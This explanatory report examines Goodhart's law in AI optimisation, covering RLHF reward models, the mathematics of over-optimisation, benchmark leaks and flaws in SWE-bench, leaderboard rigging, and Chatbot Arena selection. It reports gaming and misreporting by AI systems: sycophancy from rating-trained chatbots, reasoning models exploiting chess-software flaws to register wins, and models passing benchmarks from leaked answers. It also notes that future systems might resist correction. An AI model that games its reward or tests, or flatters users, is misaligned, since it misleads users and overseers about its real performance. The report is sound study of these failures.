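# Optimising AI for Test Scores and Human Approval: What It Does to Systems and to Society

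## Proxies, scores and approval: the background

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each response. The company behind a chatbot wants it to be useful, but usefulness depends on what happens after the user closes the window, such as whether the code ran or the medical advice was right, and the company cannot observe that directly. It can count the ratings, so it may train the chatbot to produce responses that earn more thumbs-ups. OpenAI partly did this in a 2025 update of its GPT-4o model, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered users.

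The ratings partly reflect usefulness, since a user whose program runs is more likely to press thumbs-up than one whose program crashes. But a user who cannot check a drug dosage may reward a confident tone, a user who hoped for praise may reward praise, and many satisfied users don't rate the answer. Training on the ratings therefore makes the chatbot better at whatever gets high ratings, whether or not it is useful.

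In this example, usefulness is the goal and the share of thumbs-up ratings is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of a goal that is hard to measure. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a system is pushed towards high scores on the proxy. It comes from training, which adjusts the system itself, and from selection, as when a company builds twenty versions of a chatbot and releases the one that users rate highest. Longer training and more candidate versions both increase it. Light pressure on a decent proxy often helps, but heavy pressure tends to make the proxy a worse measure of the goal, for reasons that mathematicians can state fairly exactly.

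### Why developers need proxies at all

A modern AI system is built on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes them step by step to lower a cost function, $J(\theta)$, which gives a single number for how badly the system does with parameters $\theta$. This only works if a computer can calculate the cost function. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that in deep learning, the family of methods behind most current systems, the measure is therefore the target by definition.

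Usefulness and truth can rarely be measured directly, and asking people to score them is often impractical. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that cleans an office. Its owner would like to know how happy a person would be with the work after inspecting it for several hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Training therefore relies on easier checks, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt shows on the floor. A robot could pass both checks by sweeping the dirt under a rug.

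Sometimes the problem is the goal itself, because it combines different aims. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of a committee whose members want different things, where there may be no measure that even correlates with all their aims. Chatbot makers have a similar problem with the word "useful", which loosely covers several aims without specifying any of them. A student may want the answer tonight and also want to understand the subject by the end of term, while the company wants the student to renew a subscription.

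Careful counting does not help with these problems. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), a paper on assessing the impact of AI systems, separates whether a metric is the right one from whether its numbers are reliable. For example, a company could record every thumbs-up without error and still be measuring the wrong thing.

### Benchmarks, recommenders and chatbots

Proxies enter AI development in several ways, and three kinds of system have produced most of the evidence about their effects.

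A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A typical one might have a few thousand exam questions, scored by the percentage answered correctly. The questions stand in for something broader, such as knowledge of medicine. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) describes a benchmark task and its metric as an operationalisation, or measurable version, of a more abstract problem researchers want to solve, and notes that most results rely on a single metric. The score becomes a target when developers choose their training data, methods and final version with it in mind, even if they never train on the test questions. In a talk summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Rachel Thomas listed benchmark tasks among familiar mismatches between measure and aim, alongside citation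 counts as a sign of a paper's impact.

A *recommender system* is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, usually by predicting the user's reactions. For each candidate video or post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to click, reply or watch to the end. The software combines these estimates into one score and puts the highest-scoring items first. The recorded activity it predicts (clicks, replies, viewing time, return visits) is called *engagement*, and companies treat it as a sign of satisfaction. Google wrote in a 2012 blog post, quoted by Thomas and Uminsky, that viewers spending more time on YouTube "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, has since argued that using viewing time this way favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who come to believe that the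 rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube. This is one insider's account of an incentive, and we can't tell from it how many viewers were affected.

The third kind is a chatbot that developers have trained by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or *RLHF*. It starts as a language model, a network that has learnt from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Such a model has a *policy*, a rule for choosing outputs. For a language model the policy is a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt, and RLHF changes that distribution in three steps:

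1. People read a prompt with two or more responses to it and mark which response they prefer.
2. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate a response. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. In the usual formulation, the predicted chance that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

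   so that equal rewards mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means a chance of about 88%.
3. The chatbot writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the kinds of response that score well. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the original language model.

Developers use a reward model because training may require scores for far more responses than any team of raters could read, and a network can score them in moments. The reward model is a proxy for the raters' judgement, which is itself a proxy for usefulness. Developers can also train reward models on thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users instead of judgements from hired raters.

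Each layer can fail separately. The chatbot may find responses that the reward model scores highly but any person would dislike, for instance because the reward model overvalues length. Or it may produce responses that people prefer but should not, because they are wrong in a way the reader cannot see. Both are cases of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The second kind arises when developers rely on *gameable feedback*, which a system can make more favourable by misleading or influencing the person who gives it. The best-known example in chatbots is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with, validating or praising a user when the facts or the situation do not warrant it. None of these terms implies that the system intends anything. Training raises the probability of whatever scored well, which sometimes includes flattery.

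### Goodhart's law and its relatives

Economists and social scientists had encountered the general problem long before chatbots existed. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation looked for a measure of the money supply that had a stable past relationship to incomes and prices, then tried to steer that measure. In many countries the relationship broke down. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, remarked on this at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, claiming that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year.

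According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned online copy of what appears to be Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have disturbed these relationships anyway. But the breakdowns looked most extreme for the measures that the banks had picked as targets. The entry describes the law as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis behind it. To explain why the relationships break down, McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge academic, repeats a reference book's point that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. When the authorities restrict one kind of money, people can hold another kind that the measure leaves out.

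The American social scientist Donald Campbell had reached a similar view independently, and Manheim thinks he did so first. Campbell presented an earlier version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. He held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. His clearest example came from Texarkana, where private contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to each pupil's gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test, so the scores meant little and, more seriously, the children had spent their lessons on the wrong thing. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that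 they lost their value when the score became the aim of the teaching.

According to Manheim, Campbell was describing people who exploit a measure, while Goodhart was describing a statistical inference that fails once the rules change. Later writers merged the two ideas. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, stated Goodhart's law as the claim that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. Strathern (1997), an anthropologist writing about the auditing of British universities, reworded this as the sentence that almost everyone now quotes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

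Strathern's version is catchier than Goodhart's and makes a stronger claim. Goodhart wrote that statistical relationships tend to break down when someone uses them for control, while Strathern's sentence covers every measure without exception. Taken literally, her version is false, since a student who aims for a high mark in a well-made exam often learns the subject. This report therefore uses *Goodhart's law* in a safer sense, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. How far and how fast this happens is an empirical question in each case.

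Goodhart's law reached a wide audience in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it, through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016). The paper lists the law among several sources of reward hacking. In its example, the amount of an office that a robot cleans is ordinarily proportional to the bleach it uses. If a designer notices this and rewards the robot for using bleach, the robot might pour bleach down the drain. The correlation holds only while the robot uses bleach to clean, and the reward gives it a reason to use bleach in other ways.

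Amodei and colleagues also argued that the same causes keep recurring in such failures, in answer to the objection that the failures have little in common and only show that particular designers chose badly. For example, a system may see only part of the situation its designer cares about, or a learnt reward function may have errors that a search can find. If the causes do recur, the failures call for research as well as more care. Their examples were mostly thought experiments and small demonstrations, and they conceded that developers of the relatively simple systems of the time could often spot a broken objective in testing and easily replace it.

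Thomas and Uminsky extended the argument from hypothetical robots to institutions, in a paper that grew out of the blog post *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019). They argue that optimising metrics is central to most current AI, so AI inherits the known faults of metrics: people game them, they favour the short term, and online they record what people do in settings that companies have built to be addictive. In one of their cases, which involves no gaming, researchers looked for the factors in medical records that best predicted a stroke, and found accidental injury, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies among them. Strokes appeared in the records only when someone had gone to a doctor, had the tests and received the billing code, so the model had largely learnt to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

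Thomas and Uminsky's claim that AI makes the problem worse because it optimises metrics is plausible but needs more support than they give it. They chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases show that such failures happen but give little indication of how often. Several don't involve AI. In one, staff at English hospitals gamed a four-hour limit on emergency waiting times. Official figures recorded 90% of patients as seen in time, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been. The paper does establish that gaps between measures and aims are common, and that AI developers are not exempt from them. Thomas and Uminsky recommend keeping metrics but using several at once, alongside qualitative accounts and the views of the people affected.

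### From a chosen proxy to new training data

Claims that optimised AI systems change society usually rest on a chain of causes. Developers choose a proxy and optimise a system for it. The system's behaviour changes. The people who use the system then change in what they believe, want or do, and their changed behaviour becomes data for the next round of training. For the thumbs-up chatbot, someone who asserts the whole chain has to show four things:

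1. The company trains or selects on the ratings, and does so hard enough to matter. The best evidence is the company's own account of its methods. A button on the screen proves little, since the company may only use it to find bugs.
2. This training changes the responses. Researchers can give the same prompts to the model before and after, and check, for example, whether a weak poem now gets more praise.
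3. The changed responses change people. Showing this takes a comparison between similar users of different versions, ideally with chance deciding who gets which, and a measure of belief or conduct that does not depend on the ratings. A *preference shift* is a change in what a user wants or believes that the system serving that user has caused.
4. The changed users give different feedback, and the next version learns from it. This calls for records across several versions of a product, which companies hold and outsiders seldom see.

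Evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. A model can become more flattering without its users believing the flattery, and even if users do change their minds, later models may not be affected. Uncertainty also compounds, so someone who is 80% sure of each of the four links, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure of the whole chain.

The last link can also hold when the third fails. Amodei and colleagues describe software that shows popular advertisements in larger type. An advertisement that gets a brief burst of clicks is enlarged, which brings it more clicks, until it permanently dominates the page. The clicks were meant to measure how useful people found each advertisement, but over time they mostly reflect how large the software made it. This can happen without anyone's tastes changing, so a feedback loop in the data is, on its own, weak evidence that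 the people who produced the data have changed.

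## Why strong optimisation separates a proxy from its goal

When a developer optimises a proxy harder, progress towards the goal may continue, stall or reverse. The outcome depends largely on why the proxy and the goal differ.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation breaks the link between a metric and a goal. All of them can occur in AI systems:

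- *Regressional* failure comes from noise. A reward model's score reflects partly the quality of a response and partly error. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of many responses therefore tends to keep one with a lucky error.
- *Extremal* failure occurs when optimisation pushes a system into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the chatbot keeps lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping.
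- *Causal* failure occurs when someone acts on a feature that accompanies quality but does not produce it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- *Adversarial* failure involves another agent that has goals of its own and exploits the metric. Gao and colleagues use the term for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, and they thought the models in their study too weak to do so. Newer models come closer. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, cite an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models to win against a chess program. The models often exploited flaws in the software to register a win, once they had inferred that they could not win by legal play.

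These failures often occur together, but they need different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes regressional failure as the easiest to fix, because ordinary statistics can correct for noise. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behaviour.

The online post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair, because Goodhart was describing relationships that broke down when central banks tried to use them, whereas noise is present before anyone optimises. The regressional case is still a useful baseline because it shows how much disappointment a developer should expect when nothing else has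 gone wrong.

### Picking the best of 100

Suppose each candidate response has a true value $V$ and the reward model adds an error $X$, so the proxy score is $U = V + X$. Let $V$ and $X$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer generates $N = 100$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Researchers call this *best-of-N* sampling.

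The variance of the proxy is $1 + 1 = 2$, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winning response scores about $2.51 \times 1.41 = 3.55$ on average. To find its true value, we can use an identity that Gao and colleagues prove for this case. With both means at zero, it reads

$$E[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

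Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's true value averages about 1.77.

The score of 3.55 overstates the winner's true value, but selecting on the proxy still helps. A response picked at random would average 0 in true value, and a developer who could see the true values would average 2.51. Selecting on a proxy that is half noise achieves about 70% of that possible gain. With 10,000 candidates, the winner averages about 5.45 on the proxy and 2.72 in true value, so the result improves even as the gap between proxy score and true value widens.

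A worse proxy gives a smaller gain. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, the top-scoring response out of 100 scores about 7.9, but its true value is only about 0.8. A developer who knows the variances can discount the score accordingly. This corrects the estimate of the response's value but doesn't change which response is selected, so some of the loss is unavoidable.

In this model, true value always rises with the proxy score, so this kind of regressional failure can waste effort but cannot make further optimisation harmful.

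### When large errors are common

That result depends on how rare large errors are. A normal distribution has *light tails*, meaning that extreme values are very rare. For example, the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 10 is about 1 in $10^{23}$. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function.

Suppose the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $1/x^3$, for every $x$ of at least 1. The standard deviation of this error is about 0.87, smaller than before, but one error in a thousand now exceeds 10. The table gives the average true value of the candidates a developer keeps, with $V$ normal as before.

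| Candidates kept, by proxy score | Average true value with normal error | Average true value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top 0.0001% | 3.5 | 0.03 |

When errors are normally distributed, a very high score usually means that the true value and the error are both fairly high. If the errors are heavy-tailed, such a score usually comes from an enormous error on an ordinary response. Mild selection works well in both cases, but extreme selection on a proxy with heavy-tailed errors loses nearly all the gain in true value.

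Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error in a proxy score is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the developer raises the required score, the average true value of the candidates that pass returns to the average for all candidates. If the error is independent but has a sufficiently light tail, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of those that pass rises without limit. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They also prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

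Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but they could search only a tiny part of the space of possible texts, and a light-tailed distribution of scores suggests light-tailed errors without proving them.

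Even when errors have light tails, strong selection can fail to raise the true value if the errors depend on that value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which mediocre candidates get noisy scores while very good and very bad ones get exact scores. Very high scores go almost entirely to mediocre candidates with lucky errors, so stricter selection eventually stops raising the true value. A reward model might behave like this if it judged clear successes and failures well but made large errors on the answers in between.

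### Goals with parts left out

A proxy can also fail because its designer omitted something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when such an omission must lead to a bad outcome. In the paper's model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point the system can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

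One of their examples is a recommender system whose designers value advertising income, worthwhile engagement, varied content and a healthy community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only income and engagement, because variety and community health are harder to measure.

Suppose that income and engagement start at 1 each, and variety and community health at 7 each. This uses the whole budget ($1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100$) and gives a total value of 16. As the system shifts resources into income and engagement, the total rises at first, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy is then only 10, and the system can raise it further by taking more from variety and community health. If no attribute can go below zero, the proxy ends at about 14.1, with variety and community health both at zero. Total value is then also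 about 14.1, less than at the start.

The general theorem allows much larger losses. Under two conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy to the limit eventually brings total value down to any chosen level or below, however low that level is and whatever optimisation method the system uses. First, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, a large enough change to the world in any direction must either be impossible or leave total value below the chosen level. The second condition is often reasonable when resources are limited and each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the last.

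The assumptions fail in several ordinary situations:

- The system may be far from the limits of its resources. Better training can make a chatbot both more accurate and clearer, without taking anything from either.
- The omitted attribute may have a floor that limits the damage, as in the recommender example.
- The system may be unable to affect the omitted attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system holds omitted attributes constant, a suitable proxy rises only when total value does.
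- People may change the proxy. If the system wastes no resources, and its designers keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time, they can secure an improvement at each step.

Companies do revise their metrics, so the last exception matters in practice. But the exception applies only if they notice a decline in something the current metric doesn't measure. The theorem is most worrying for a company that optimises one metric hard for years and rarely checks anything else.

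### How far a policy has moved

To compare these models with real training, researchers need a measure of how far optimisation has changed a policy. The usual one is *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Take a response from the new policy and work out how many times more probable it is under the new policy than under the original one. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, over responses from the new policy:

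$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\pi_0$ is the original and $y$ runs over the possible responses. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical and large if the new policy often produces responses that the original would almost never produce. For best-of-$N$ sampling it equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$, using natural logarithms, so choosing the best of 100 responses gives a divergence of about 3.6.

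In RLHF, developers usually add a penalty based on KL divergence. It keeps the policy close to the kinds of text the reward model learnt to judge, which should limit extremal failure. Kwa and colleagues showed that the penalty cannot guarantee protection when errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier $1/x^3$ example, errors above 1,000 affect one response in a billion. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time gains about 15 points of average proxy reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. By using even larger and rarer errors less often, it can get the same gain at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Training may not find such a policy, but the penalty doesn't rule it out.

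### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how true reward changed as they optimised a proxy. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used its judgements on about 100,000 pairs of responses to train and test the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against each proxy.

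True reward rose at first and later fell, while proxy reward kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the true reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(a - b\,d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(a - b\log d)$$

Here RL stands for reinforcement learning, and reward is measured relative to the original policy, which scores zero. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The coefficient $b$ controls the decline, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to extremal failure.

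With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, values chosen only for easy arithmetic, the best-of-$N$ formula gives a true reward of 0.9 at $d = 1$. True reward peaks at $d = 5$, where it is $5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 2.5$. At $d = 10$ it is $10 \times (1 - 1) = 0$, so the optimised policy is no better than the original. With this formula, true reward always returns to zero at twice the distance of the peak. With the reinforcement learning formula, it declines more slowly and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

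Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, where $d$ is about 2.4. They then tested it with up to 60,000 candidates, where $d$ is about 3.2, and its predictions held. This is better evidence than a formula fitted to all the results afterwards, but the test covers a modest range of $d$. Reaching $d = 5$ by best-of-$N$ would take about 200 billion candidates per prompt.

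Reward models that were larger or trained on more data gave higher true reward and less over-optimisation. Enlarging the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters left the point at which true reward peaked almost unchanged. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not measurably improve true reward for a given distance from the original policy.

Kwa and colleagues' theorem implies that true reward should not fall if errors are light-tailed and independent of value. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues had found that true reward did fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent of value, because the features that fooled the reward model also made the responses worse. If so, developers need to worry about ordinary, systematic errors at least as much as about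 rare, enormous ones.

The main weakness of the study is that its "true" reward came from a larger model. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the proxy chose "A sponge", which the larger model scored at 0.48. With 30,000, the proxy chose an answer about potholes, which the larger model scored higher, at 0.55. Most people would presumably prefer the sponge. The study measured how a small reward model departs from a large one, but not how the large one departs from people. The GPT-3 models are also several generations old, so the fitted numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

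### A recent case in legal reasoning

In the workshop paper *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) found a similar split between proxy and goal in a newer model. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion parameters, using a proxy that rewarded legal citations, legal jargon and length, but not correct answers. They tested the model on 320 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, before and after training.

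During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Missing answers, which Sahoo and Shenk counted as wrong, account for the whole fall. The model gave an answer in the required format 90.0% of the time before training and only 10.9% of the time afterwards.

The likely cause is a length limit of 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model was instructed to put its answer last, but the proxy kept rewarding extra length beyond this limit. Responses therefore grew until they reached it, and many may have been cut off before the answer. The model may instead have learnt to avoid answering. Sahoo and Shenk say that a test with a higher limit would distinguish between the two explanations.

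If the first explanation is right, this is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Space was the limited resource, the answer was the attribute the proxy left out, and the system used the space for what the proxy rewarded.

The result is weak evidence about whether the model became worse at law. On the roughly 35 questions it still answered, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell on a smaller test set, but it answered only five questions there, and its starting accuracy of 50% was no better than guessing. Sahoo and Shenk used one model and one training run, with a proxy they had designed to ignore correctness. Their study shows how quickly a model can stop meeting a requirement that the proxy leaves out, but it does not estimate how often commercial training goes wrong in this way.

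### Can developers find the breaking point?

Given these results, a developer who optimises a decent proxy and stops in time should still do better than one who refuses to optimise at all. When a proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent, stronger optimisation keeps helping. Even the proxies that eventually failed in Gao and colleagues' experiments improved true reward at first. Omissions do no damage if the proxy covers what matters or the system cannot affect what is left out.

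Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. Whether it helps or harms depends on how the tail of the gap between proxy and goal compares with the tail of the goal itself. Nobody can calculate that gap for a general-purpose AI system, because nobody can write down the system's true goal as a mathematical function. They conclude that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default and that AI development needs a principled limit on optimisation.

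A developer cannot tell from the proxy score alone when further optimisation starts to harm the true goal. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score kept rising after the true reward had begun to fall, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress.

But people can often measure something they cannot define. No formula captures good medical advice, yet doctors can check a sample of a chatbot's answers at several stages of training. Gao and colleagues' successful forecast shows that a developer with such measurements can sometimes predict how true reward will behave under stronger optimisation than anyone has yet tried. This is a limited counterexample to the strongest version of the claim. Their "true" reward was easy to measure, and they warned that their formulas may no longer hold once systems can manipulate the proxy. Doctors' ratings would also be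 an imperfect proxy for patients' health.

The claim that harm is the default has weaker support. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs they rely on cover only specific families of distributions. They argue that the gap between proxy and goal can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves unconstrained. This argument makes harm plausible, but it doesn't establish how heavy the tails are in any actual system.

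One limit that Maier and colleagues propose is to stop optimisation early enough to leave a safety margin, but choosing a sensible margin also requires at least a rough idea of where the danger begins. A developer can increase optimisation in steps, check the goal independently after each step, and go back if the results get worse. This works when a company can reverse its mistakes, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update. But Maier and colleagues are chiefly concerned with future systems that resist correction, which a developer might not be able to roll back.

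## Benchmark scores as targets

To know when optimisation starts to do harm, a developer needs a measurement that the optimisation has not already distorted. Benchmarks are the obvious candidate, because anyone can put the same questions to a model and apply the same scoring rule. But high scores also attract customers, investors and press attention, which gives developers a reason to raise them even in ways that don't improve the underlying ability. A company can publish only its best result, or tune its model to the tastes of the people who vote on it. A model can also score well because test questions leaked into its training data or because the test is faulty.

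### Leaked answers and faulty tests

One of the best-documented cases is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each problem comes from the public history of an open-source project. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before the project's programmers dealt with it, and has to write the change. Automatic tests that the model cannot see then check that the change works and has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

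To try to make the set fair, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 candidate problems, three engineers to each, and remove those with vague descriptions or unreasonable tests. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the problem description never mentioned. In one problem, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails. Other tests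 checked for features that the description had left out.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where faults are likely to be concentrated. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. A model that solved all the other problems would score 83.6%, so a model already scoring 80.9% had little left to gain by honest programming.

OpenAI also looked for leaked answers by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems in the set. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description omitted, and the approximate software version that introduced it.

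Leaked answers and faulty tests make each other worse, because when a test requires an unstated name, a good programmer will fail it but a model that has seen the answer will pass. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark and stopped reporting them. The evidence that models had seen some of the answers is strong, but OpenAI did not estimate how many of the 80.9 points came from leaks, so the effect on scores is less clear.

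OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from Scale AI. On its 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that set too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a largely automated review found 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

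Some of these faults lower scores, such as tests that reject correct work, while others raise them, such as tests that accept an incomplete fix. If the engineers were right, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so a model scoring 80.3% must have earned at least 14 of those percentage points on broken tasks. Tests that accept incomplete work account for some of this, but the engineers chose that as the main fault in only 9.4% of all tasks, so about 5 points or more must have come from tasks with a different main fault. A model can pass those by guessing the project's conventions or by having seen the answer, and the score doesn't show which it did.

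### How much leakage it takes to win

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a score depends on leaked questions, because the leading companies keep their training data secret. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect such leaks. Many leaderboards combine results from dozens of datasets. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, examine how many of those datasets a developer would have to train on to reach the top, which can be studied without detecting leaks.

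Which datasets a developer should train on to top a leaderboard depends on how the leaderboard combines the results. If it averages them, the best strategy is to train first on the datasets where the model scores lowest. Suppose there are ten datasets, the leading model averages 80, and a challenger averages 70. The challenger is 100 points behind in total. If its two worst scores are 40 and 50, training on those two datasets until it scores 100 on both adds 110 points, which is enough to win.

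Some leaderboards use the *mean win rate* instead. For each dataset, they calculate the share of models that a given model matches or beats, and then average those shares. Huge gains on a few datasets help much less under this method, because a model can't do better than first place on any dataset.

Gordienko and colleagues calculated the minimum for every model on two real leaderboards. One covered 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The other covered 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the median across models, so half the models would need this many datasets or fewer.

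| How the leaderboard combines results | MMLU, out of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard, out of 24 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Matching or beating each rival on at least half the datasets | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

These medians describe typical models, many of which rank well below the top. A company with a strong model needs far fewer datasets. On MMLU, three of the 22 models, including the existing leader, could lead the averaged ranking by training on five subjects or fewer. When models were ranked by mean win rate instead, only the existing leader could.

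Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest set of datasets to train on is, in general, computationally intractable under the mean win rate. This offers little protection in practice, since they found the exact answers for both leaderboards with standard software. Their estimates may, however, make cheating look easier than it is. They assume that training on a dataset raises its score to 100% and harms nothing else, whereas real training on leaked questions may raise that score less and lower scores on other datasets.

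The mean win rate has its own drawback, because a model's result depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. HELM, the project whose MMLU results Gordienko and colleagues used, chose average scores for a newer leaderboard in 2025 partly for that reason. Gordienko and colleagues show how vulnerable a leaderboard is to cheating, but their study isn't evidence that any particular developer cheated.

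### Chatbot Arena and the best of 27

A leaderboard can avoid leaked questions by using new ones. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the answer they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings using essentially the same formula as the reward models described earlier. The difference between two models' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Its ranking became one of the most closely watched in the industry.

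For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site had let some companies test many unnamed variants in private and publish the score of only one. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025, and 10 that Google tested between January and March of that year. They found none from academic laboratories.

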